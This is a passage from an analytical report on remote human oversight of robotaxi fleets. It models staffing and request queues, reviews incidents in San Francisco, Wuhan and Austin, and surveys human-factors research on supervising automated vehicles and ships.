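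The fleet has grown since then, to around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. To keep the February ratio, Waymo would have needed 93 to 105 agents on duty. It may have fewer, because it told the senator that it expected requests per mile to keep falling and would adjust staffing to match.

Chinese operators have reached similar ratios. WeRide (2026), which runs robotaxis in China and the Middle East, told investors in March that one remote assistant now covered 40 vehicles, up from 10 in 2024. In May, WeRide (2026) said that its services abroad had not yet reached that ratio. The company presents the change as a saving in labour costs.

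The ratio of remote operators to vehicles can also reflect regulation. According to Human Progress' short commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. They were concerned about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. A company under such a rule might employ many more operators than its cars need, so its ratio would be poor evidence of how capable its software is.

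Waymo's ratio rules out one person steering each car from a distance, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the cars need advice. Human Progress nevertheless takes it as hard evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. If each answer takes an agent 20 seconds, seventy agents working without a pause could give 12,600 answers an hour. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week average about 2,400 an hour, so the staff could in principle answer five requests per ride, or one for every two miles driven. The real number is probably far lower, since a centre needs spare capacity, but the staffing figure alone doesn't establish this.

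### The fan-out formula

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person must spend on it before it can be left alone again.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

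If a vehicle drives for 120 seconds between requests and each answer takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is (120 + 20) / 20, or 7 vehicles per agent. While the first vehicle drives by itself for 120 seconds, the agent can help six others for 20 seconds each. Seventy agents could therefore support 490 such vehicles.

The formula also gives the time each vehicle must go between requests at a given ratio. If each answer takes 20 seconds, a ratio of 10 vehicles per person requires at least three minutes between requests from each vehicle, and a ratio of 40 requires 13 minutes. If WeRide's agents were equally busy in both years and their answers took equally long, its cars must have come to need help much less often. But quicker answers or busier agents could also have produced the same ratio.

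Interaction time includes the time an operator needs to work out what the car has encountered, which may be most of the total when the scene is difficult. With Koopman's estimate of 45 seconds, the fan-out in this example would fall from 7 to less than 4.

The formula underestimates how many operators a fleet needs because it assumes that only one vehicle needs help at a time. In a real city, two may need help at the same moment, or several hundred may need it after the same event.

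### When requests arrive faster than answers

A simple queue model shows what happens then. Each vehicle goes through a repeated cycle. It drives for Z seconds, sends a request, and waits R seconds until it has received its answer, so one cycle lasts R + Z seconds. If there are N vehicles, the centre answers X = N / (R + Z) requests per second. Rearranging this gives the response time:

R = N/X − Z

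The following example uses a published figure of 70 agents. The other inputs are assumptions: 800 vehicles are in trouble at once, each sends a request 120 seconds after receiving its last answer, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. A local emergency could plausibly involve 800 vehicles. Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles that drove at some point in the area of San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, though not necessarily all at the same time.

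With every agent busy, the centre answers 70 / 20 = 3.5 requests per second. The response time is then 800 / 3.5 − 120, or about 109 seconds. Answering still takes 20 seconds, and the vehicle spends the other 89 waiting for an agent. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 vehicles have a request open.

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. "Demand" is the number of requests the vehicles would send if none of them had to queue.

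| Case | Vehicles | Seconds between requests | Agents | Demand per second | Capacity per second | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 120 | 70 | 5.7 | 3.5 | About 109 s |
| Half as many requests per vehicle | 800 | 240 | 70 | 3.1 | 3.5 | About 20 s |
| Twice the staff | 800 | 120 | 140 | 5.7 | 7.0 | About 20 s |
| Half the vehicles | 400 | 120 | 70 | 2.9 | 3.5 | About 20 s |

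In the last three cases, the agents can keep up, so R is roughly the time an answer takes. The formula with X at full capacity no longer applies, because some agents are idle. If requests arrive evenly, there is almost no queue up to 490 vehicles, the number the fan-out formula gave. Beyond that, each additional vehicle adds about 0.3 seconds to every vehicle's wait.

In this model, a company can get the same response time with better on-board software or with more agents at the centre. To avoid a queue, the centre needs at least N × S / (Z + S) agents, where N is the number of vehicles, S is the time per answer, and Z is the time between an answer and that vehicle's next request. For 800 vehicles and 20-second answers, that comes to 115 agents if Z is two minutes, 62 if it is four, and 26 if it is ten.

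Staffing would therefore have to grow only if the fleet expanded faster than the cars improved, which may well happen at a company adding cities quickly.

The centre can also reduce the number of requests by sending information to the fleet, since one message can save agents from answering the same question hundreds of times. After the power cut, Waymo introduced outage warnings, so its cars ask for confirmation at fewer dark traffic lights. In the model, these warnings lengthen Z just as better on-board software would.

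### What the model leaves out

The example is too pessimistic in some respects because of what it omits. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, so the queue would be shorter if they withdrew those requests early enough. A car with an open request may also still be driving, so 380 open requests would not mean 380 stationary cars. The example also assigns all of Waymo's staff to one emergency but assumes that the company keeps its vehicles on the road throughout, when it could take them out of service.

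Other omissions make it too optimistic. The 70 agents also serve every other city. Each may answer only the types of request they are certified for, and the agents abroad do not handle the most complex events, so not every agent can take every request. Real requests arrive in bursts, so queues can form even when average demand is below capacity. Stopped cars may also block other cars, which then send their own requests, shortening Z when the staff are already falling behind.

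The model also treats every answer as correct. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, and a long queue puts pressure on them to answer faster. Cutting the answer time from 20 seconds to 10 would double the centre's capacity and, in the example, clear the queue, but it would also give agents less time to notice important details, such as that the vehicle ahead is a school bus.

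A company can bring in extra agents faster than it can improve its software, which may take months to develop and test. Waymo says it can add agents when one of its centres fails. These agents must be trained and available at that hour. Taking vehicles off the road, as Zoox does when its staff are overstretched, requires no extra staff, but passengers lose their rides and the vehicles still need somewhere to go.

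Finally, the model leaves out cars that do not detect a problem and so never join the queue. Adding agents would not help these cars, which need better onboard perception.

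## What happens when the control centre is overloaded, cut off or wrong?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, robotaxis had four kinds of trouble relevant to the claim. In San Francisco, they sent more questions than staff could answer. In Wuhan, China, they stopped together in traffic, probably after losing contact with the operator's servers. In Austin, a car acted on a wrong answer from staff, and in San Francisco again, cars sat in holiday traffic until some ran out of charge. These are a few selected incidents, known because they went wrong in public. They have no comparison group, because nobody has run a similar fleet through the same blackout without a control centre. Companies also don't publish how often their staff prevent trouble.

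### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors at a hearing in March that this worked at first, but problems built up towards evening as more and more cars asked a remote agent to confirm that they could go, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

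Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, an average of more than eight for each of the 829 vehicles the company counted in the affected area. Some of the cars requested confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo admitted to state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but did not say how many cars had stalled.

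When a car asks an agent for confirmation, the agent decides whether it may proceed, so for some cars that evening a delay at the centre had the same effect as an order to stay put.

The backlog also delayed calls to the telephone line that Waymo keeps for police and firefighters, who needed help moving its cars. The city's dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for these delays as well, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to clear its vehicles.

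The centre did help later in the evening. City officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Waymo said most passengers on the road had finished their trips by then. A single car could not have known about the city's appeal or worked out which cars should leave first. But the city may have prompted the order. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company complied. He wanted Waymo to be more proactive next time. Tow-truck operators still spent hours hauling Waymos away, which suggests that a fleet command does little for a car that is already stuck.

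One interpretation is that the centre had too few staff. More agents would have kept the queue short, and staff on a separate hotline would have answered the dispatchers. Koopman and Cummings call for extra permits for large fleets for this reason. Another interpretation is that the cars should not have been requesting confirmation. Cummings told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power, and every licensed driver is supposed to know the rule for a dark signal. Waymo's cars could already apply that rule, but the company had added the confirmation check as a precaution when its fleet was small.

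The second reading fits the stalled cars better, since Waymo's remedy was to reduce the need for the check. The first fits the hotline, because software in the car cannot take a dispatcher's call or send a tow truck. A third possibility is that the blackout knocked out mobile networks and cut the cars off from the centre, as experts suspected at the time. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog, but if some cars did lose their connection, more agents would not have helped them.

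Jain told the supervisors that, with its new outage warnings, Waymo could message the whole fleet and the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The car then decides whether to cross, instead of the agent, but the company decides when that rule applies, and its message has to reach the car. If a blackout takes down the mobile network first, the cars could be left following their earlier, more cautious rule with no way to reach an agent. Software that recognised an outage by itself, for instance after meeting several dark signals in a row, would not depend on the company's message.

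### The Wuhan stoppage

Three months later, robotaxis stopped in Wuhan without a power cut. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, ran more than 1,000 driverless cars there. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that some were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars had stopped, a traffic officer said in a video cited in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into moving traffic. Police recorded no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

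Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, gives passenger Lu Guanggu's account of a car that stopped on an elevated stretch of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer, the app still showed the trip as active, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the onboard emergency call system responded, and the 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

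The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure". On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of an investigation, but they have not done so. By early September Baidu had not explained the cause or its corrective measures either, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return.

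The leading explanation is therefore informed guesswork. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, states as fact, without naming a source, that the link failed and the cars then followed their fallback rule of stopping where they were. Neither account explains why about a tenth of the fleet stopped or what the other cars were doing at the time.

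If the explanation is right, each car did what its designers intended, and the result was still dangerous. Stopping in the lane can be a reasonable minimal risk condition for one car with a fault. When a hundred cars stop at once on ring roads, they obstruct traffic and rescue staff cannot reach them all. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) argues that this kind of correlated failure comes with centrally managed fleets, because the cars share servers and other infrastructure. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, said that driverless technology may be safer on average than human drivers but "still go wrong in completely new ways".

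The unanswered calls and slow rescue support the case for a stronger control centre. Analysts who spoke to Wang called for backup servers and links, and for operators to intervene sooner once a fault appears. Lu's account lends this some support, since the car moved to a safer place once the emergency system had responded. But that move also supports the case for better on-board software. If the car was able to leave the carriageway then, it may have been able to do so an hour earlier, and it needed a connection rather than a repair. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. On-board software that can reach the roadside is more robust than a backup link, which can fail along with the main one, but it cannot replace the staff who answer frightened passengers.

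### China's permit freeze

China's government reportedly responded by restricting the whole industry. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in late April that the authorities had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, and that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to another city (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). It also reported that three agencies, including the industry ministry, had told local governments to review their programmes and strengthen safety monitoring. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries did not comment (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, The Standard).

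Permits have since been gradually resuming in some cities, after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a second Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources and carried by The Star. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan on 1 April and returned to some outlying districts in August, though a customer in one of them found that orders went through but no car came.

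Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped, kept their existing services but could not expand them. This freeze was a sensible precaution only if their cars also depended on a server link, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was justified without a published cause. Regulators have also imposed a freeze for reasons other than safety. According to Bloomberg, they had paused approvals for several months from late 2024 to calm Wuhan residents who feared that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

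### Holiday gridlock in San Francisco

The third stoppage is the hardest to attribute to the centre. On 4 July 2026 a larger crowd than expected came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, many in their own cars. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a line of stalled Waymos also blocked Edie Road, a key connecting road in the Presidio, the park next to the bridge. Some ran out of battery in the queue, and crews had to tow them away. Waymo has not said how many.

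Waymo's cars were one of several causes of the disruption. By 9 p.m. two-thirds of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, according to figures Uber sent the city's supervisors. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed it for blocking key roads. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos part of a "stew of bad things". Waymo attributed the disruption to severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Waymo said that some of its cars drove off once the traffic cleared and that all of them remained fully autonomous throughout, according to its statement in The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

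Nobody has reported a backlog of requests that night, so there is little evidence that the cars depended too much on remote staff. The argument that they did rests on how the cars behave in a group. According to KQED, Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, has said that when the leading car in a queue gets confused, those behind it "turn into paperweights". If that happened on Edie Road, better software in the leading car would have released the others. Better software could also have sent a car home while it still had enough charge. Once the exits were jammed, though, even a very capable car could have done little.

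The stronger criticism is that the centre used its powers too late. Waymo chooses where its cars go, and it knew the date of the fireworks, even if it did not foresee the closures. It could have capped the number of cars entering the Presidio or kept out those with low batteries. Such limits require planning and information from the city about closures, but not the power to take over a car. The cars could not easily have made this decision individually, because each car's software would detect no harm in adding one more taxi.

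City officials concluded instead that the company should not be the only one to decide. Lurie asked the state's transportation secretary for new standards requiring robotaxi companies to prove, before deployment, that they could cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns. The mayor's letter cited both the blackout and the fireworks. Mandelman wanted state regulators to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events. Both had to ask the state to act because it regulates robotaxis in California. Waymo replied that it had served other big events successfully, including football World Cup matches and the NBA All-Star Weekend.

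### The school bus in Austin

In the school bus case, the link worked and an agent was available. The Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 and was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles drove past the bus while it waited. After the agent wrongly answered "No", the Waymo set off and the car behind followed it. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and has not yet determined the probable cause.

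Waymo's software had passed school buses by itself the previous autumn, so this incident doesn't show that the car should have ignored the human. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were obstructing it and drove on to clear the way.

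Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and corrected software had reached every affected car by 17 November. Waymo issued a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of twelve citations and no collisions. Here the centre found and repaired a defect that each car's software had treated as correct driving, but this took eight weeks, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime.

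Waymo's onboard software therefore failed in the autumn, and its control centre failed in January. People who favour a stronger centre would ask for better-trained agents or a second opinion before anyone releases a car near children. Those who think the cars depend too much on the centre would say that the car had already stopped safely and only needed to wait until the bus folded in its stop arms. One rule could address both concerns. The software could act immediately on an agent's advice to keep waiting, but require stronger evidence before acting on advice to go. The drawback is that some cars would wait behind buses with broken lights.

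A third option, suspending service while pupils were getting on and off buses, needed no improvement in the software or the agents. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to do this, according to Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company. The district had by then documented 19 incidents. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined. If Waymo had agreed, its car would probably not have been on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning, and the agent would not have given the wrong answer.

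School bus incidents continued after the recall. The NTSB began investigating another case from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query does not mean that the fix failed, and NHTSA has yet to establish how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

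Remote staff were more useful after a collision the same January. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The car had to brake on its own because no agent could have responded in time, but afterwards a person could find out what had happened and call for help. This is a better model for the minutes after a crash than the response of the Cruise car that pulled over without waiting for an answer.

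### Which way the remedies moved authority

The companies and public authorities had different powers, and they reached for different remedies.

| Incident | Remedy or proposal | Whose | Direction of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Outage messages that let cars cross dark signals without asking | Waymo | From remote agents to the cars, when the company allows it |
| Blackout | Pausing service and ordering the fleet to park | Waymo | From the cars to the company, for one night |
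| Wuhan | Freeze on new permits and an industry review | Chinese government | From companies to the state |
| Wuhan | Draft national standard requiring cars to cope without a link | Chinese government | From remote staff to the cars, by order of the state |
| July gridlock | Readiness standards, or a ban during major events | San Francisco officials | From companies to the state, if it agrees |
| School buses | Software update to keep cars stationary | Waymo | Remains with the cars, under a corrected rule |
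| School buses | No driving at pick-up and drop-off times | Austin's school district | Remains with Waymo, which declined |

The remedies give the car more authority over decisions that take seconds, such as crossing a junction or finding the roadside, and give the company or the state more authority over whether a fleet should be in a place at all. None of them gives a remote agent more direct control over a moving car. Two of them reduce the need for a live human answer, which is hard to reconcile with the presupposition version of the claim. It is also hard to argue that on-board protection is enough, because the cars had no information about the city's appeal to clear the streets and could not have planned for the fireworks.

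An operator may also have the power to restrict its vehicles but not use it. Waymo could technically have kept its cars away from Austin's school buses and limited the number near the fireworks, but it had commercial reasons to keep driving, as any taxi company would. This supports the modest public-authority version, in which an outside body can order the restriction. But that body needs to be able to act narrowly as well as firmly. A ban on driving past schools for two hours a day would have cost Waymo little, while China's freeze held back an entire industry for months over a fault that nobody has publicly explained.

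## How well can people supervise machines from a distance?

An override's reliability depends on the person who uses it. The agent in Austin misjudged the school bus despite having a working link, a view from the car and a yes-or-no question to answer. Long before the first robotaxi, researchers were studying why people make mistakes when supervising machines, mainly in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Their findings cast doubt on whether a human supervisor is a dependable backup for a machine that rarely fails.

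### The ironies of automation

In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes how engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but still leave the operators the tasks that the engineers could not work out how to automate. She points out that this can take away the easy parts of the job and make the hard parts harder.

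The operator of an automatic system has to watch it and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of monitoring the same person may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but an operator who has to act immediately doesn't have that time.

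Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also usually install an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. A person therefore cannot check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

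Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training. This applies less to robotaxi agents than to someone watching a single ship, because a pool of agents serving thousands of cars gets regular practice with ordinary questions. But each agent may still encounter a crash or a misleading view of a school bus only once or twice in a career.

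### Better automation, less aware supervisors

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, developed the concept of situation awareness, whose three levels are perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which people overseeing automation become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as the automation becomes more capable and reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary of this work, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

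The conundrum is a problem for the growth version of the claim, because if more autonomous machines need a stronger human override, they need it just as people become worse at using it. Better automation can still make the whole system safer. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. An improved machine fails only 10 times, and its bored supervisor catches half, so five get through. The system is safer because the machine improved, even though the supervisor catches a smaller share of the failures.

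Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the general pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They calculated rank correlations, where +1 means a measure rose consistently with the degree of automation, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
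|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation helped in routine work but hurt when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. Their workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

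The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It still led the researchers to recommend that people keep some part in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

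These correlations measure how consistent the effects were, not how large, and most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to expect trouble when automation fails, but a robotaxi company cannot use it to estimate how many mistakes its agents will make.

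### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

Staff at a centre can watch the machines constantly, or the machines can alert someone when they need help. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested both in a simulator with 32 participants, all either gamers or ship navigators. Each participant first dealt with an event that the automation had detected and handed over. They then had to detect a second event and take control themselves.

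Participants watched passively for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to act. The longer wait affected their boredom but made only a minor difference to their performance. This is more encouraging than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but the experiment ended at about that limit, and a working shift lasts much longer. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on cars as also mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more once the automation was on. Lapses of attention are a serious risk of constant watching, but how soon they begin seems to depend on the task.

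Calling people only when they are needed spares them hours of boredom, but they must then work out what is happening before they can help. Most measurements of how long this takes come from drivers inside a car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Understanding the scene takes longer. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. At 30 mph, a car travels 36 metres in 2.72 seconds and 94 metres in 7 seconds.

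A remote operator is likely to need longer than someone in the car, who can feel it brake and hear the traffic. The remote operator has to build a mental model of the scene from a video feed (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021). Koopman's 45 seconds to a minute is an estimate rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for a confusing, unfamiliar scene. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) finds that unsafe actions by human controllers of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

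The other weakness of waiting for a call is that the machine has to detect its own trouble. A centre can reduce this dependence without having someone watch every screen. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, gave remote operators a timer showing how long a vehicle had been stationary, and an alert 10 seconds after it stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. It is triggered by the vehicle stopping, so the vehicle doesn't have to detect that it needs help.

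An alert like this could reveal a car stuck behind a parked lorry, but it would miss one driving smoothly into closed roadworks, because that car has not stopped. Catching it would take another automatic check, such as comparing the car's position with a map of reported closures. Each additional check leaves less for a human watcher to do, but the watcher must still stay alert for failures that nobody has thought to build an alarm for, which Bainbridge considered impossible.

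### Several machines at once

Supervising several machines adds to both problems. In the ship experiment, participants performed worse with three vessels than with one. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants with no experience of remote control guided simulated automated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through.

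Participants rated their workload on a 20-point scale, and the average rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. As the number of cars grew, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. On average, the cars strayed about a quarter further from the centre of the lane with four requests than with one. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate.

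This was close to a best case, because the participants were young and fresh and the simulator had no signal delay. The suggested limit is on the number of requests that arrive together, not the number of vehicles assigned to each agent.

A sudden increase in the number of machines may itself be a problem. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. After a jump of eight or more, participants were less accurate than people who had already been watching a swarm of the same size. After small decreases, they tended to report a higher workload than was normal for the new number of drones,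 as if the effect of the earlier effort had not worn off.

Software would normally flag a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, so the task measures how well people keep track of many objects rather than how well they run a fleet. But the result suggests that a centre should avoid handing an agent many extra vehicles at once, even if the agent could manage the same total after a gradual increase. Large handovers tend to be hard to avoid in an emergency.

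People can supervise much larger groups if they set goals and limits, deal with exceptions, and leave the machines to control their own movements. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds this way, although the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

Commercial shipping is moving more cautiously. The Norwegian operations centre Massterly recently supervised three ships at once for the first time, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes a Japanese experiment in which an experienced captain monitored four vessels with a stable mental workload. However, the captain was watching replayed voyages and did not have to rescue any of the ships. A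 ratio of people to machines is of little use without a description of what the people have to do.

### Narrower powers, better displays and training

Supporters of remote oversight can reply that these weaknesses come partly from badly designed jobs. The best evidence for this comes from giving operators narrower powers. Colley and colleagues compared three ways of guiding a car: drawing its path with a mouse, placing a series of points for it to follow, and choosing from paths that the car proposed. Average workload was 9.7 for drawing, 8.0 for placing points and 6.1 for choosing. Cars also spent the least time waiting when participants chose from proposed paths, and participants clearly preferred this method.

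But the simulated car always offered at least one good path, so the experiment shows only that people can quickly accept a good proposal. They might not notice a bad one; in the meta-analysis, people coped worst with failures when the machine had been choosing the action. Colley and colleagues recommend keeping the option to place points as a fallback, but this would help only an operator who realises that all the proposals are wrong.

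Better displays also help. Participants in the ship experiment performed better with a decision support system. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on drone fleets, criticizes many current interfaces for making operators piece together a scene from separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. The participants wanted an all-round view and were unsure when a truck was ready to drive itself again.

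Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest that vibrates to show where danger is. Their 18 participants monitored a simulated car or drone, and after about ten quiet seconds up to three other vehicles closed in on it at 15 metres per second. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone, and reported no extra workload. Participants found drones harder to monitor than cars because threats could come from above and below as well as from the sides.

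Those ratings may exaggerate the benefit. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge of the scene. A supervisor who feels better informed but isn't could be more dangerous than one who has doubts.

The evidence for training is thinner. Bainbridge recommends regular simulator practice but notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. Experience in the traditional job may not be enough. In the ship experiment, the navigators did no better overall than the gamers, though the simulated interventions were short and may not have drawn on much seamanship. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators who seldom intervene to lose their skills and "ship sense". If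 so, companies cannot rely indefinitely on recruits who learned at sea, because fewer people will have worked there.

### Which decisions suit a distant person

Participants in the ship experiment did worse when they had 20 seconds to act than when they had 60. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable. This rules out relying on a remote person to brake for a child or swerve around a falling load, however good the display.

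Direct control can work at low speed. Colley and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Cummings and colleagues, which concludes that it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. That leaves direct control for vehicles that are travelling below 10 mph or have already pulled over. Tesla also limits remote driving to 10 mph.

People do much better when the machine can wait safely and the answer depends on context. Bainbridge describes people without time pressure as "impressive problem solvers", though a long queue of requests can put them under pressure again. A remote agent can work out that a police officer's gesture is meant for the car, that a road will stay closed all afternoon or that a passenger needs an ambulance. Managers planning for a fireworks display have days to decide how many cars to allow nearby.

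## What can safety mechanisms on board do by themselves?

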